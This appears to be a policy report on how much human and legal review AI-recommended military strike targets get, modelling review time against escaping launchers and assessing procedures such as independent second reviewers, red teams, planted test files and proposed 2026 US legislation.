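$$\text{errors missed} = s + (1 - s) \times m$$

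Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. An independent reviewer who misses 40 per cent of errors lets 20 wrong targets through. If the reviewer automatically repeats 80 per cent of the software's mistakes and misses 40 per cent of the rest, 44 get through. Each approved file would still carry two favourable results, which could make a commander more confident in those 44 wrong targets.

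Buying the second program from another company would not necessarily solve this. Two unrelated programs would find the same wrong label if they read the same outdated database, like the one behind the Minab strike, so where the programs get their evidence matters more than who makes them.

It also matters who controls the software's settings. An operations staff under pressure to produce targets could raise the threshold for a legal warning until few files triggered one. A separate legal chain could instead set the threshold, test the software on past mistakes and record every warning that a commander overrode. The lawyers would also need access to the original images and intercepts, because even a lawyer who is independent of the commander depends on the software if they read only its summary.

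## When does waiting cost more than it saves?

Waiting does more harm than good when a genuine target is likely to escape or kill people during the delay, and another look is unlikely to reveal a mistake. A missile launcher on a roadside can leave or fire within minutes. If the target is a fixed building that poses no immediate threat, an extra half-hour of review usually takes little more than staff time.

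### The military case for speed

Mobile missile launchers give commanders one of the best reasons to hurry. In the 2026 war, Iranian crews could set up and fire in as little as 10 minutes from a prepared site, and may have needed up to 30 minutes more on a roadside or in a field, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026). A solid-fuel missile can launch within minutes, while a liquid-fuel one needs several dozen minutes of fuelling in the open, according to Ynetnews' *Game-changer partnership*. A headquarters that took 20 minutes to approve a strike would often be too late to stop a solid-fuel missile, but might still stop a liquid-fuel one.

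The heat of a launch gives away the launcher's position, but by then the missile is in the air and the crew is about to leave. In the 1991 Gulf War, strike aircraft crews saw 42 Iraqi Scud launches but could find the target well enough to attack in only eight cases, according to an official survey quoted in Frontline's *weapons*. One Scud killed 28 American military personnel at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and injured another 100, according to GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive. Surveillance is much better now. Drones over Iran caught launchers as they left their tunnels, and slow approvals would have wasted some of that advantage.

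A fast hunt for missile launchers can save lives even if it destroys few of them, because crews who fear an attack may hide instead of firing. Iraqi launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days of the war to about one a day afterwards. In Iran, the United States said launches fell by almost 90 per cent in four days. Some of that drop may have had other causes, such as crews saving missiles for later. Launches also continued after the drop, and The Express Tribune reported in March that those at Gulf targets had levelled off at around 21 a day.

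Delay can also kill troops who are waiting for help. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan forces and their American advisers at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. Five American service members, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter died. Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) attributes the late arrival of fire and air support partly to poor planning. The investigators called the operations centre's response "inadequate and ineffective, contributing directly to the loss of life", according to Truthout's *officers absent as afghan ambush killed five us troops*.

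The troops ambushed at Ganjgal blamed General McChrystal's limits on artillery and airstrikes, but investigators rejected that explanation. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) suggests that officers were probably more worried about hitting their own side. Associated Press (2012) reported that an Australian inquiry also rejected a soldier's claim that a comrade had died in Afghanistan because of inadequate air support. Late support can clearly lead to deaths, but rules that protect civilians are not always the cause of the delay.

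David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, worries about targets that escape and kill people later. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he says restrictive rules led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asks. Nobody can know, since another leader might have ordered the same attacks. But his question is fair, because counts of civilians killed by airstrikes leave out people killed by targets that escaped.

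Commanders also want to act before the enemy can respond. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop. Destroying a headquarters in the first hour of a war prevents the enemy from using it to direct later attacks. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls for an immediate response to "time-sensitive" targets, which include valuable targets that may soon disappear and those that endanger friendly forces. In a war with China, Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At 10,000 a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would require about 139 people working twelve-hour shifts.

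### Information ages while people review it

A long review can also leave a commander with less accurate information. The Pentagon admitted that a Scud launcher could move five miles in ten minutes, which could leave an aircraft with 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. If a launcher can drive in any direction at *v* miles a minute, the area it could be in after *t* minutes is:

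$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A launcher moving at half a mile a minute could be anywhere within an area of less than one square mile after one minute and about 707 square miles after thirty. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The search may be much easier if the launcher has to stay on roads, or if a drone can follow it while staff review the strike.

Different kinds of information about a building go out of date at different rates. Its purpose may stay the same for years, but a family may come home within the hour, and an empty street may fill in seconds. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on the file could learn much more about the building's purpose, but by then the picture of the street is nearly useless, so somebody has to check the street again just before the strike.

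### A simple model of review time

A simple model can illustrate how the benefits of a longer review shrink. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has published data on how quickly targeting staff find wrong targets. Suppose the share of wrong targets that a reviewer catches after *t* minutes is:

$$\text{share caught} = c \times (1 - e^{-t/10})$$

Here *c* is the share of wrong targets that the available evidence could reveal. If *c* is 0.6, the reviewer can never catch more than 60 per cent of the wrong targets, however long the review lasts. The 10 means that the reviewer finds about 63 per cent of the errors that the evidence could reveal in the first ten minutes, and about 63 per cent of those that remain in the next ten.

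The table applies the model to 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. The last column covers a separate case in which the targets are mobile launchers and half of those still in place leave every 15 minutes.

| Review time per target | Wrong targets caught, *c* = 0.6 | Wrong targets caught, *c* = 0.9 | Reviewer hours for 1,000 targets | Launchers lost during review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 4 | 17 | 5% |
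| 10 minutes | 19 | 28 | 167 | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 28 or 29 | 43 | 500 | 75% |

When *c* is 0.6, the first ten minutes of review catch one wrong target for about every 9 working hours, and the next twenty minutes catch one more for about every 35. A headquarters with a fixed number of staff might do better to use those hours elsewhere.

Better evidence can help more than extra time. If an independent source, such as a new satellite image, raises *c* to 0.9, a ten-minute review catches about as many wrong targets as a thirty-minute review without it. The headquarters would save time if staff spent less than 20 minutes per target getting and reading the image. If the file on the Minab school contained only the old military label, *c* for that error was close to zero.

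Military researchers use the same curve to describe how long soldiers take to find a target in a scene. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) explains that the curve levels off below 100 per cent because soldiers often fail to find a target even with unlimited time. A cluttered scene lowers that limit and slows the search. These findings make the curve plausible for target review, but noticing that a naval building has become a school is a very different task from spotting a tank in a picture.

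### When should the review stop?

A commander should keep reviewing for as long as the expected harm avoided by another minute exceeds the expected loss from waiting. For a launcher, the condition is:

$$p \times H \times \Delta C > (1-p) \times V \times \Delta L$$

On the left, *p* is the chance that the target is wrong, *H* is the number of people a mistaken strike would kill, and *ΔC* is the extra share of wrong targets that another minute would catch. On the right, *V* is the number of people the launcher would kill if it escaped, and *ΔL* is the extra share of launchers that would leave in that minute.

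The Gulf War gives a very rough value for *V*. Iraq fired 86 missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the Dhahran strike alone killed 28 people, which is about one death for every three missiles. Suppose an escaped launcher fires one missile and kills a third of a person on average, that a mistaken strike kills ten people, and that 5 per cent of targets are wrong. If *c* is 0.6, the first minute of review saves about 0.029 lives on average and loses about 0.014. The review is worth continuing for about 13 minutes.

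That answer depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the launcher would fire three missiles instead of one, even the first minute of waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents, so the best choice in the model is to strike immediately. If half of the suspected launchers were really something else, the best choice is to review for more than an hour, by which time nearly all the real launchers would have left.

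In 1991, the share of mistakes may have been even higher. Allied aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but the official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on infrared and radar. Such mistakes waste bombs, and hitting a tanker truck may also kill its driver. The survey is therefore evidence both that launchers escape quickly and that crews who hurry can attack the wrong vehicle.

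A fixed building will still be there after the review, so *ΔL* is zero, but ageing information and staff time still limit how long the review should take. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each minute that a family arrives unseen, and that this would make the strike as harmful as hitting a wrong target. With the same 5 per cent error rate, the risk from waiting overtakes the benefit of review after about 27 minutes. Checking the building again just before the strike would allow a longer review.

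Some targets can be urgent even though they can't move. A fixed air-defence battery may shoot down an aircraft while staff review its file. A commander whom the attacker wants to kill may leave a house before the review ends. Review time should depend on what would be lost by waiting, not only on whether the target can move.

### How far can anyone trust the model?

The model's rates could be badly wrong. *Recent improvements in modeling time limited search* (Edwards, Vollmerhausen and colleagues, 2002) found that trained observers located military targets much faster than expected when they had a time limit. If strike reviewers also speed up under a deadline, a short review would catch more errors than the model predicts. But the laboratory experiments on AI advice suggest that hurried reviewers might also follow more of the software's mistakes.

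Reviewers also differ in skill. In one experiment described in *What probability distribution describes search?*, 42 observers looked for targets in 69 simulated images. The best observer's chance of finding a target was 76 per cent above average with the older type of imagery and 36 per cent above average with the newer type. Choosing better reviewers could therefore improve a short review without making it longer.

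A second reviewer can help too. If two independent reviewers could each eventually catch 60 per cent of wrong targets, together they could catch 84 per cent, because both would miss only 16 per cent. But the evidence that observers search independently is mixed even in simple visual tasks, and two analysts who read the same outdated file would probably miss the same error.

The launcher's half-life is also a guess. With a half-life of 40 minutes instead of 15, a ten-minute review would lose 16 per cent of launchers instead of 37. The smooth curve may also be misleading, because a crew that needs ten minutes to fire will probably stay that long. A five-minute review might therefore lose no launchers if it began as soon as the crew stopped, but the commander usually doesn't know how long the launcher has been there.

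The model also leaves out correct targets that reviewers wrongly reject. If they rejected 2 per cent of the 950 correct targets, they would lose 19, as many as the wrong targets caught in ten minutes. They could correct the mistake the next day if the target were a building, but a launcher might be gone by then.

Agreeing on how to compare the deaths is even harder. A commander might count the death of one of their own soldiers as twice as bad as that of a foreign civilian. In the 13-minute example, doubling the value placed on the missile's victims cuts the useful review to less than half a minute. Others would object to treating these deaths as interchangeable at all, because the attacker directly kills the civilians in a mistaken strike, while the enemy kills the people hit by its missile.

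A commander can't legally decide whether to wait based on this calculation alone. The model can help a headquarters decide where an extra minute of review would be most useful, but its result doesn't make a doubtful target lawful.

### How many targets could have waited?

Most American targets in Iran were probably known before the aircraft took off. Forces struck more than 13,000 targets, including 4,000 "dynamic" ones that appeared once aircraft were in the air, according to figures from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*). Staff had apparently chosen the other 9,000 or so, about 69 per cent, before take-off.

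We can't tell from these figures how many targets were fixed, because dynamic targets could include buildings that analysts had just found as well as launchers, and a planned target could be a ship about to leave port.

The target types only partly show how many targets were fixed. Caine counted more than 450 ballistic missile storage facilities and 800 drone storage facilities, which together made up nearly 10 per cent of all targets and were almost certainly fixed. He also counted more than 2,000 command and control nodes and more than 1,500 air-defence targets, but some of those could have been vehicles. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists headquarters buildings and intelligence sites among the targets, but gives no numbers for them. The fixed share was therefore at least a tenth and probably much higher, but nobody can calculate it from public figures.

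Fixed targets were probably most common at the start. At a 31 March briefing, published in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Hegseth reported 200 dynamic strikes in a single night, and Caine said control of the air was allowing a shift towards mobile targets. The opening attack, which hit the Minab school, probably relied more on targets that staff had chosen in advance.

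A headquarters could give launchers and fixed buildings very different amounts of review time. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 targets in the model are launchers and 700 are fixed buildings, with the same error rate in both groups and *c* at 0.6. Reviewing every target for ten minutes would catch 19 wrong targets and lose about 105 real launchers. Spending one minute on each launcher and nearly 14 minutes on each building would take the same number of staff hours, but would catch about 17 wrong targets and lose only 13 launchers.

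Militaries can also do much of the review of fixed targets before a war starts. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* gives the example of the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven bombers dropped 14 bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, but planners had spent years studying the targets and developing the weapon. *The Hour That Worked* acknowledges that a few closely watched sites are much easier to check than a long target list, and that most operations cannot follow a set plan. It argues that even a fast campaign should keep a fixed point at which staff confirm that the data are current.

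Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster decisions can also spread mistakes faster. If a force takes a day to discover that a database contains old records, it may have used those records many more times when attacking 1,000 targets a day than when attacking 100.

### When commanders call too many targets urgent

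Any rule that allows a shorter review for urgent targets gives people a reason to call more targets urgent. In Syria, an American special operations unit called Task Force 9 could bypass the lawyers and analysts who normally checked its strikes by claiming self-defence. By late 2018, it was making that claim for about 80 per cent of the airstrikes it called in, according to an estimate by an Air Force officer quoted in *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times.

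Some of those claims may have been valid. The unit's own soldiers were usually well behind the front line, but the rules also covered people who showed "hostile intent" and threats to local allies. A former officer said the unit interpreted the rules broadly. The speaker in a WVAS radio interview about a strike cell called Talon Anvil said the cell turned to self-defence claims because the commander in charge would too often "say no or wait".

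On 18 March 2019, the task force claimed self-defence for a strike on a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz. Its officer saw no civilians on a drone's standard-definition video. Staff in Qatar were watching the same place through a better camera and could see women and children, but they didn't know a strike was coming. Central Command later said the bombs killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not be sure about the other 60. It said the strike was justified because local forces had reported they were in danger of being overrun.

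Even if that danger was real, a quick call to Qatar might have revealed the crowd. An urgent strike may leave no time for a full review but enough time to ask one question of the person with the best view. In the model, a call like this raises *c* sharply and takes perhaps a minute.

Wrongly treating a fixed target as urgent can do a lot of harm for no military benefit. If staff reviewed each of the 1,000 targets in the model for one minute instead of thirty, they would catch about 3 wrong targets instead of 28 or 29. If every target was a building that would still be there half an hour later, the shorter reviews would only save staff time.

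Armies may not know how often they make this mistake. Mark Odom, a retired American general, writes in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that divisions in US Army exercises uniformly abandon their deliberate targeting plans on the day and strike targets dynamically. He adds that the divisions don't track the damage from planned and dynamic strikes separately, so they can't tell which process produced the results.

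## Which review procedures make the best use of the time?

A short review probably does the most good if reviewers record what a target looks like before they see the software's answer, and if a strike based on old information must wait until someone has looked at newer information. A second signature from someone who has read the same file adds much less. The evidence comes mostly from hospitals and laboratory tasks, because no armed force appears to have published a trial of these procedures on real targets. The staff times in the table are rough estimates.

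| Procedure | Error it mainly addresses | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Longer windows for riskier targets | Wrong object, too few civilians in the estimate | Minutes to hours |
| Limit on files per shift | Anything missed through haste or fatigue | None, but it needs more staff |
| Recheck of old imagery | Outdated information | About 15 minutes if an image exists |
| Stop with a recorded override | Known gaps in the file | A few minutes |
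| Judgement before advice | Wrong object | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Second reviewer with separate sources | Wrong object, outdated information | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Red team | Wrong object | 10 minutes or more |
| Planted test cases | None directly, but they measure how many errors reviewers catch | One extra file in every 20 |
| AI checker | Outdated information, missed schools and homes | Seconds, plus time spent on its alarms |

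### Which targets should get a longer window?

A headquarters can set the length of a review according to how many civilians a mistake could harm and how soon the target could leave or attack. A bunker in the desert might get five minutes, and a building beside a block of flats might get an hour. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies of nurses who check each other's medicines, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach, with compulsory checks for the most dangerous drugs.

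Someone has to classify the target before the review, though, and may rely on the same information that the review should test. American records labelled the Minab school a military building, so a rule based on labels could have given it one of the shortest reviews. A rule based on the surroundings, such as the distance to the nearest home or clinic on an ordinary map, would be safer. Casualty forecasts have a similar weakness. Dorsey warns that commanders may anchor on the software's first figure even when later information suggests a different one. If the first figure is too low, the target also gets a shorter review, which is less likely to correct the error.

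Very strict thresholds can cause long delays. Planners of the 2015 air campaign in Syria told retired general David Deptula that approving a target could take more than 45 days. He blamed a rule that staff could attack some targets only if they were certain the strike would cause no collateral damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian hospital units, provides only weak evidence against checking just the riskiest cases. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked every drug, which suggests that something other than the checking rule explains much of the gap. For example, units with many errors may have introduced the narrower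 rule in response.

Longer review windows also require enough reviewers. At ten minutes per target, someone who reviews for ten hours of a twelve-hour shift can complete 60 files. A limit on each reviewer's workload should count every file, including rejections, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects many targets could keep being assigned more. Commanders could still get around the limit by borrowing untrained staff or listing several buildings as one target.

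The evidence on workload is indirect. *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* describes a Turkish children's ward where errors fell from 28 to 21 per cent of doses after the hospital increased the number of nurses per patient. The hospital made four other changes at the same time, so the effect of the extra nurses is unknown. Zhao and colleagues give a clearer example of what happens without enough staff. After a Malaysian newborn unit retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, second checks of drug calculations fell from 79 to 5 per cent of doses, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one.

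### Old images and stops that people can't dismiss

An age limit on imagery depends on how quickly places change. If 2 per cent of buildings change use each year, the chance that a record is wrong after *t* years is:

$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - 0.98^{t}$$

If a target file had a 2 per cent chance of becoming wrong each year, the chance of it being wrong would be about 0.5 per cent after 90 days and 13 per cent after seven years. Among 300 files, that would mean one or two wrong files after 90 days and about 40 after seven years. The 2 per cent is invented, but American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

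Each file needs two dates, one for the latest image and one for the last time a person confirmed what the place was used for. Otherwise, staff could add a new image and leave the old label unchanged.

Commanders could reportedly bypass the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stop would instead keep the target off the approved list until someone supplied the missing evidence or signed an override giving a reason. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar change at an American children's hospital, which added a second person's check of infusion pumps to the pause before a procedure and to the electronic record. Over 24 rounds of adjustments, the share of cases with a check rose from zero to 90 per cent, and staff caught four programming errors with little delay.

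Recorded overrides can become a formality if staff paste the same reason into every file. In another American hospital, stickers for a second nurse's signature raised the share of insulin doses with a recorded check from 35 to 72 per cent, but a signature doesn't prove that the nurse checked the dose. A headquarters should require a separate override for each target and track how often commanders use them. If commanders override 80 per cent of stops, either the stops are triggered too easily or commanders are ignoring them.

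### Judging before seeing the software's answer

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

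| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, people did about equally well with and without the designs. One likely reason is that the designs also made people follow correct advice less often, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a headquarters that chose its software by user satisfaction could pick a less effective design.

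A newer experiment found a better balance. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave classroom problems to 240 trainee teachers. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who answered first got 54 per cent right, compared with 37 per cent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the scores were 65 and 66 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

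But people may abandon a correct first answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of those who had not yet seen its answer judged correctly, against 37 per cent of those who had. After the first group saw the AI's answer, only 43 per cent were still correct. That was not clearly better than the 34 per cent among people who had seen it from the start.

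A targeting staff could guard against this by keeping the reviewer's first answer on file and having someone else resolve any disagreement with the software. That would not help if the reviewer and the software made the same mistake. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI advice more when it matched their own judgement, so a shared mistake could leave the reviewer more confident and less likely to look again.

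Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Experience does not fully protect reviewers against wrong AI suggestions either. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

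The most realistic test used a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to choose drug doses before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers set no time limit, though they allowed about seven minutes per patient. The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones.

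If targeting reviewers did the same with 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, they would stop about 42 wrong targets and 276 correct ones. The correct targets that were fixed buildings would only need another look, but many that were mobile launchers would escape during the delay. Reviewers would probably catch fewer errors than the doctors did, because the unsafe doses were extreme and a wrong target can look ordinary.

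### A second reviewer and a red team

Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. The nurses did more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but Zhao and colleagues report that only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and these checks were no better than a check by one nurse.

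Each double check of medication took 6.4 minutes on average, according to the abstract reprinted in IVTEAM's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*. At that rate, double-checking 1,000 targets would take 107 hours, or nine people each working one twelve-hour shift, and might bring no benefit.

Other hospital studies are more favourable to double-checking. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses checking and 2.98 with one. Patient Safety Learning (2020) notes that errors in Westbrook's study were also rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, but those nurses may simply have been more careful.

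For a second check to be independent, the reviewer must not see the first analyst's answer or the software's, and should use different evidence. If the first analyst used satellite images, the second could use intercepted calls or reports from people nearby. Both should record their answers before comparing them, because junior staff may not want to contradict a superior. Zhao and colleagues found that some junior nurses hesitated even to ask senior ones for a check.

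A red team is a person or group assigned to argue that the target is civilian. It addresses confirmation bias, which contributed to the Kabul drone strike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar method in medicine, in which doctors name an alternative diagnosis before they accept the first one.

No published trial appears to have tested red teams on strike decisions, but argument alone may not achieve much. In the simulated ward, a researcher playing a nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change a doctor's mind and succeeded 5 per cent of the time. The doctors may have been right to resist, since the nurse offered no new evidence. A red team would be more useful if it could order another observation or delay the strike until someone answered its question. Each objection should also have to name something that staff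 can check, because "There might be civilians inside" applies to nearly every building and would soon become routine.

### How can a headquarters tell whether reviewers catch errors?

A headquarters can add files with known mistakes to the normal queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The software must block any attack on a target in one of these test files, even if everyone approves it.

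*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a test of this kind with hospital staff in a simulated drug room. The typical participant handled six of eight planted problems correctly, but only 55 per cent of participants noticed a recorded allergy. The typical participant also completed just one of the seven steps in a double check, and ordinary records might have shown only that the check took place.

Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. A headquarters would therefore need to combine results from many reviewers before comparing a three-minute review with a ten-minute one.

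Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. If 2 per cent of real targets are wrong and the headquarters adds five planted errors to every 100 files, the share of wrong files rises to almost 7 per cent. This would help less if reviewers learned to recognise the planted files, or if the planted errors were much easier to spot than real ones.

### When would an AI checker repeat the first system's mistakes?

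Software can do some checks in seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir has demonstrated a tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The tool always checks the no-strike list, and the user chooses the radius and any other data sets. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding sources such as phone locations, social media and aid groups' photographs. This tool is separate from the feature the company added after the Minab strike.

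The time a checker saves depends on how many correct targets it flags by mistake. Suppose that it flags 90 per cent of 50 wrong targets and 20 per cent of 950 correct ones. Staff would have 235 files to examine, which would take about 39 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But five wrong targets would remain among the 765 unflagged files, which people might hardly check. In a city, a checker with a wide search radius could also flag nearly every target and so save almost no time.

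A checker is most likely to miss the proposing system's errors when both depend on the same thing.

| What both systems share | Mistake that both could make |
|---|---|
| The same database | They accept the same outdated label |
| The same images | They miss a family that stays indoors |
| Similar training data | They treat the same civilian behaviour as a threat |
| The first system's answer | The checker looks for evidence that supports it |

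Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that military models learn mainly from combat data and may treat aid workers as background noise. It compares the Kabul strike with an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed a grandmother and three girls. Before each strike, people had loaded jugs of water into a car. No public evidence shows that software flagged either car, but two models trained on footage of car bombings could both misread that scene. Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests of whether targeting software avoids recommending a strike when a protected emblem, such as a red cross, is present.

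A headquarters should also test the checker on mistakes the proposing system has actually made, since those are the kind the checker will have to catch. A checker that catches 80 per cent of randomly planted errors might catch only 30 per cent of the system's real ones.

How the checker presents its result also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. A reviewer could check a recent picture of a playground beside the label "naval building" much more easily than a score of 87 per cent for civilian use.

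### A procedure for a fixed building near homes

The disused community centre in the Airwars story could go through the following review if there were homes next door.

| Step | Staff time | What would hold the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks the no-strike list, public maps and the date of the last image | Seconds | A match, a missing date or an image more than 90 days old |
| An analyst describes the site from a new image, without seeing the old label or the software's answer | 5 minutes | Signs of civilian use |
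| The same analyst reads the whole file | 10 minutes | A conflict with the first description |
| A second analyst gives an answer from other sources | 15 minutes | Disagreement between the analysts |
| A red team gives the best civilian explanation and a way to test it | 10 minutes | An explanation that nobody has tested |
| A lawyer reads all the answers, followed by the commander | 10 minutes each | An unresolved objection |
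| A drone crew checks the street just before the attack | A few minutes | People whom the damage estimate left out |

The red team might suggest that the trucks are bringing food. If they are, people would probably come to collect it soon after a delivery, so a drone could watch the building after the next truck arrived. That might take a day, but it would give the reviewers new evidence.

The steps before the drone check take about an hour of staff time per building. For 200 such buildings, that would be 200 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 17 people. One commander would need 33 hours to read all 200 files, so the headquarters would have to divide the approvals among at least three officers or spread them over several days.

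### A procedure for a fleeting target

The commander first has to ask what is likely to happen if the force waits. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb them, but the fire wasn't doing much damage and he feared for civilians nearby. He and his wingman held back, and a gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

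Suppose instead that a drone finds what looks like a missile launcher beside some houses, and the headquarters has three minutes to decide whether to strike. Staff would need to have done much of the work already. The commander would have taken a lawyer's advice and set written conditions for such a strike, and everyone involved would share a voice channel.

In the first 20 seconds, the drone operator says what the vehicle looks like before the software's label appears on the screen. Meanwhile, the software compares the location with the no-strike list and a map. An observer with a different camera then has a minute to say what else the vehicle could be, such as a tanker truck, and whether anyone is nearby. The lawyer and the commander have the next 40 seconds. The crew uses the last minute to look at the street again, and keeps watching after launch so that it can divert the weapon if the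 weapon allows this.

If the two observers disagree about the vehicle, the force keeps tracking it and doesn't fire. The launcher may escape or launch its missile in the meantime. The next day, an officer from outside the unit reviews the recording to judge whether the target was urgent. If the unit often uses the fast procedure for targets that could have waited, it then needs approval from a higher headquarters to use that procedure.

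## Which new rules on human and legal review have been proposed?

US senators introduced six bills on military AI in 2026. They deal mostly with how the Pentagon should test and approve AI systems before using them, and none would set a minimum review time or require a lawyer to check each strike. A House bill comes closer to a rule for individual targets, because it would make commanders confirm AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI.

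| Senators | Human review | Legal check | Does it cover software that recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | "Appropriate" judgement, with two risk levels | Of the system, before development and before use | Unclear |
| Adam Schiff | Operators analyse the output under the law of war | Of some systems, before development and before use | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon |
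| Elissa Slotkin | "Appropriate" judgement over autonomous weapons | None of its own | No |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Uncertain outputs go to further human review | Of the system, before use | Yes |
| Mark Kelly | People can understand, supervise and stop the system | The system must allow people to comply with the law | Probably |
| Kelly and Tom Cotton | A study of how AI affects people's skills and judgement | None | As a subject of study |

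### What would reviewers have to do?

Several of the bills rely on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* sorts weapons into two levels by how much danger a failure would pose to human life. But it doesn't specify what a person must do at either level, so a 20-second review might satisfy both.

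Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require commanders and operators to "analyze the output, in accordance with the Law of Armed Conflict", which would make legal judgement part of the operator's job. The bill also requires "independent review and analysis" before a system attacks targets that nobody has authorised. A designated commander would do this review, so although it would be independent of the software, it might not be independent of whoever wants the strike. The same commander would be accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", so one general could be accountable for hundreds of strikes without having looked at any of them.

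Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require procedures for "elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". This would help when software marks a result as uncertain, but not when it gives a wrong result with high confidence. Another clause could matter more for review time, because it requires that the people accountable for a system have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. Someone with a few seconds per target arguably lacks that ability.

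Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* has the only numerical test. The bill bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement and supervision, but the defense secretary could waive the ban for up to a year at a time. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people doing the same job. The test doesn't apply to AI targeting in general, and it doesn't account for the number of targets. At a 5 per cent error rate, people identifying 100 targets make five mistakes, while software identifying 1,000 makes 50.

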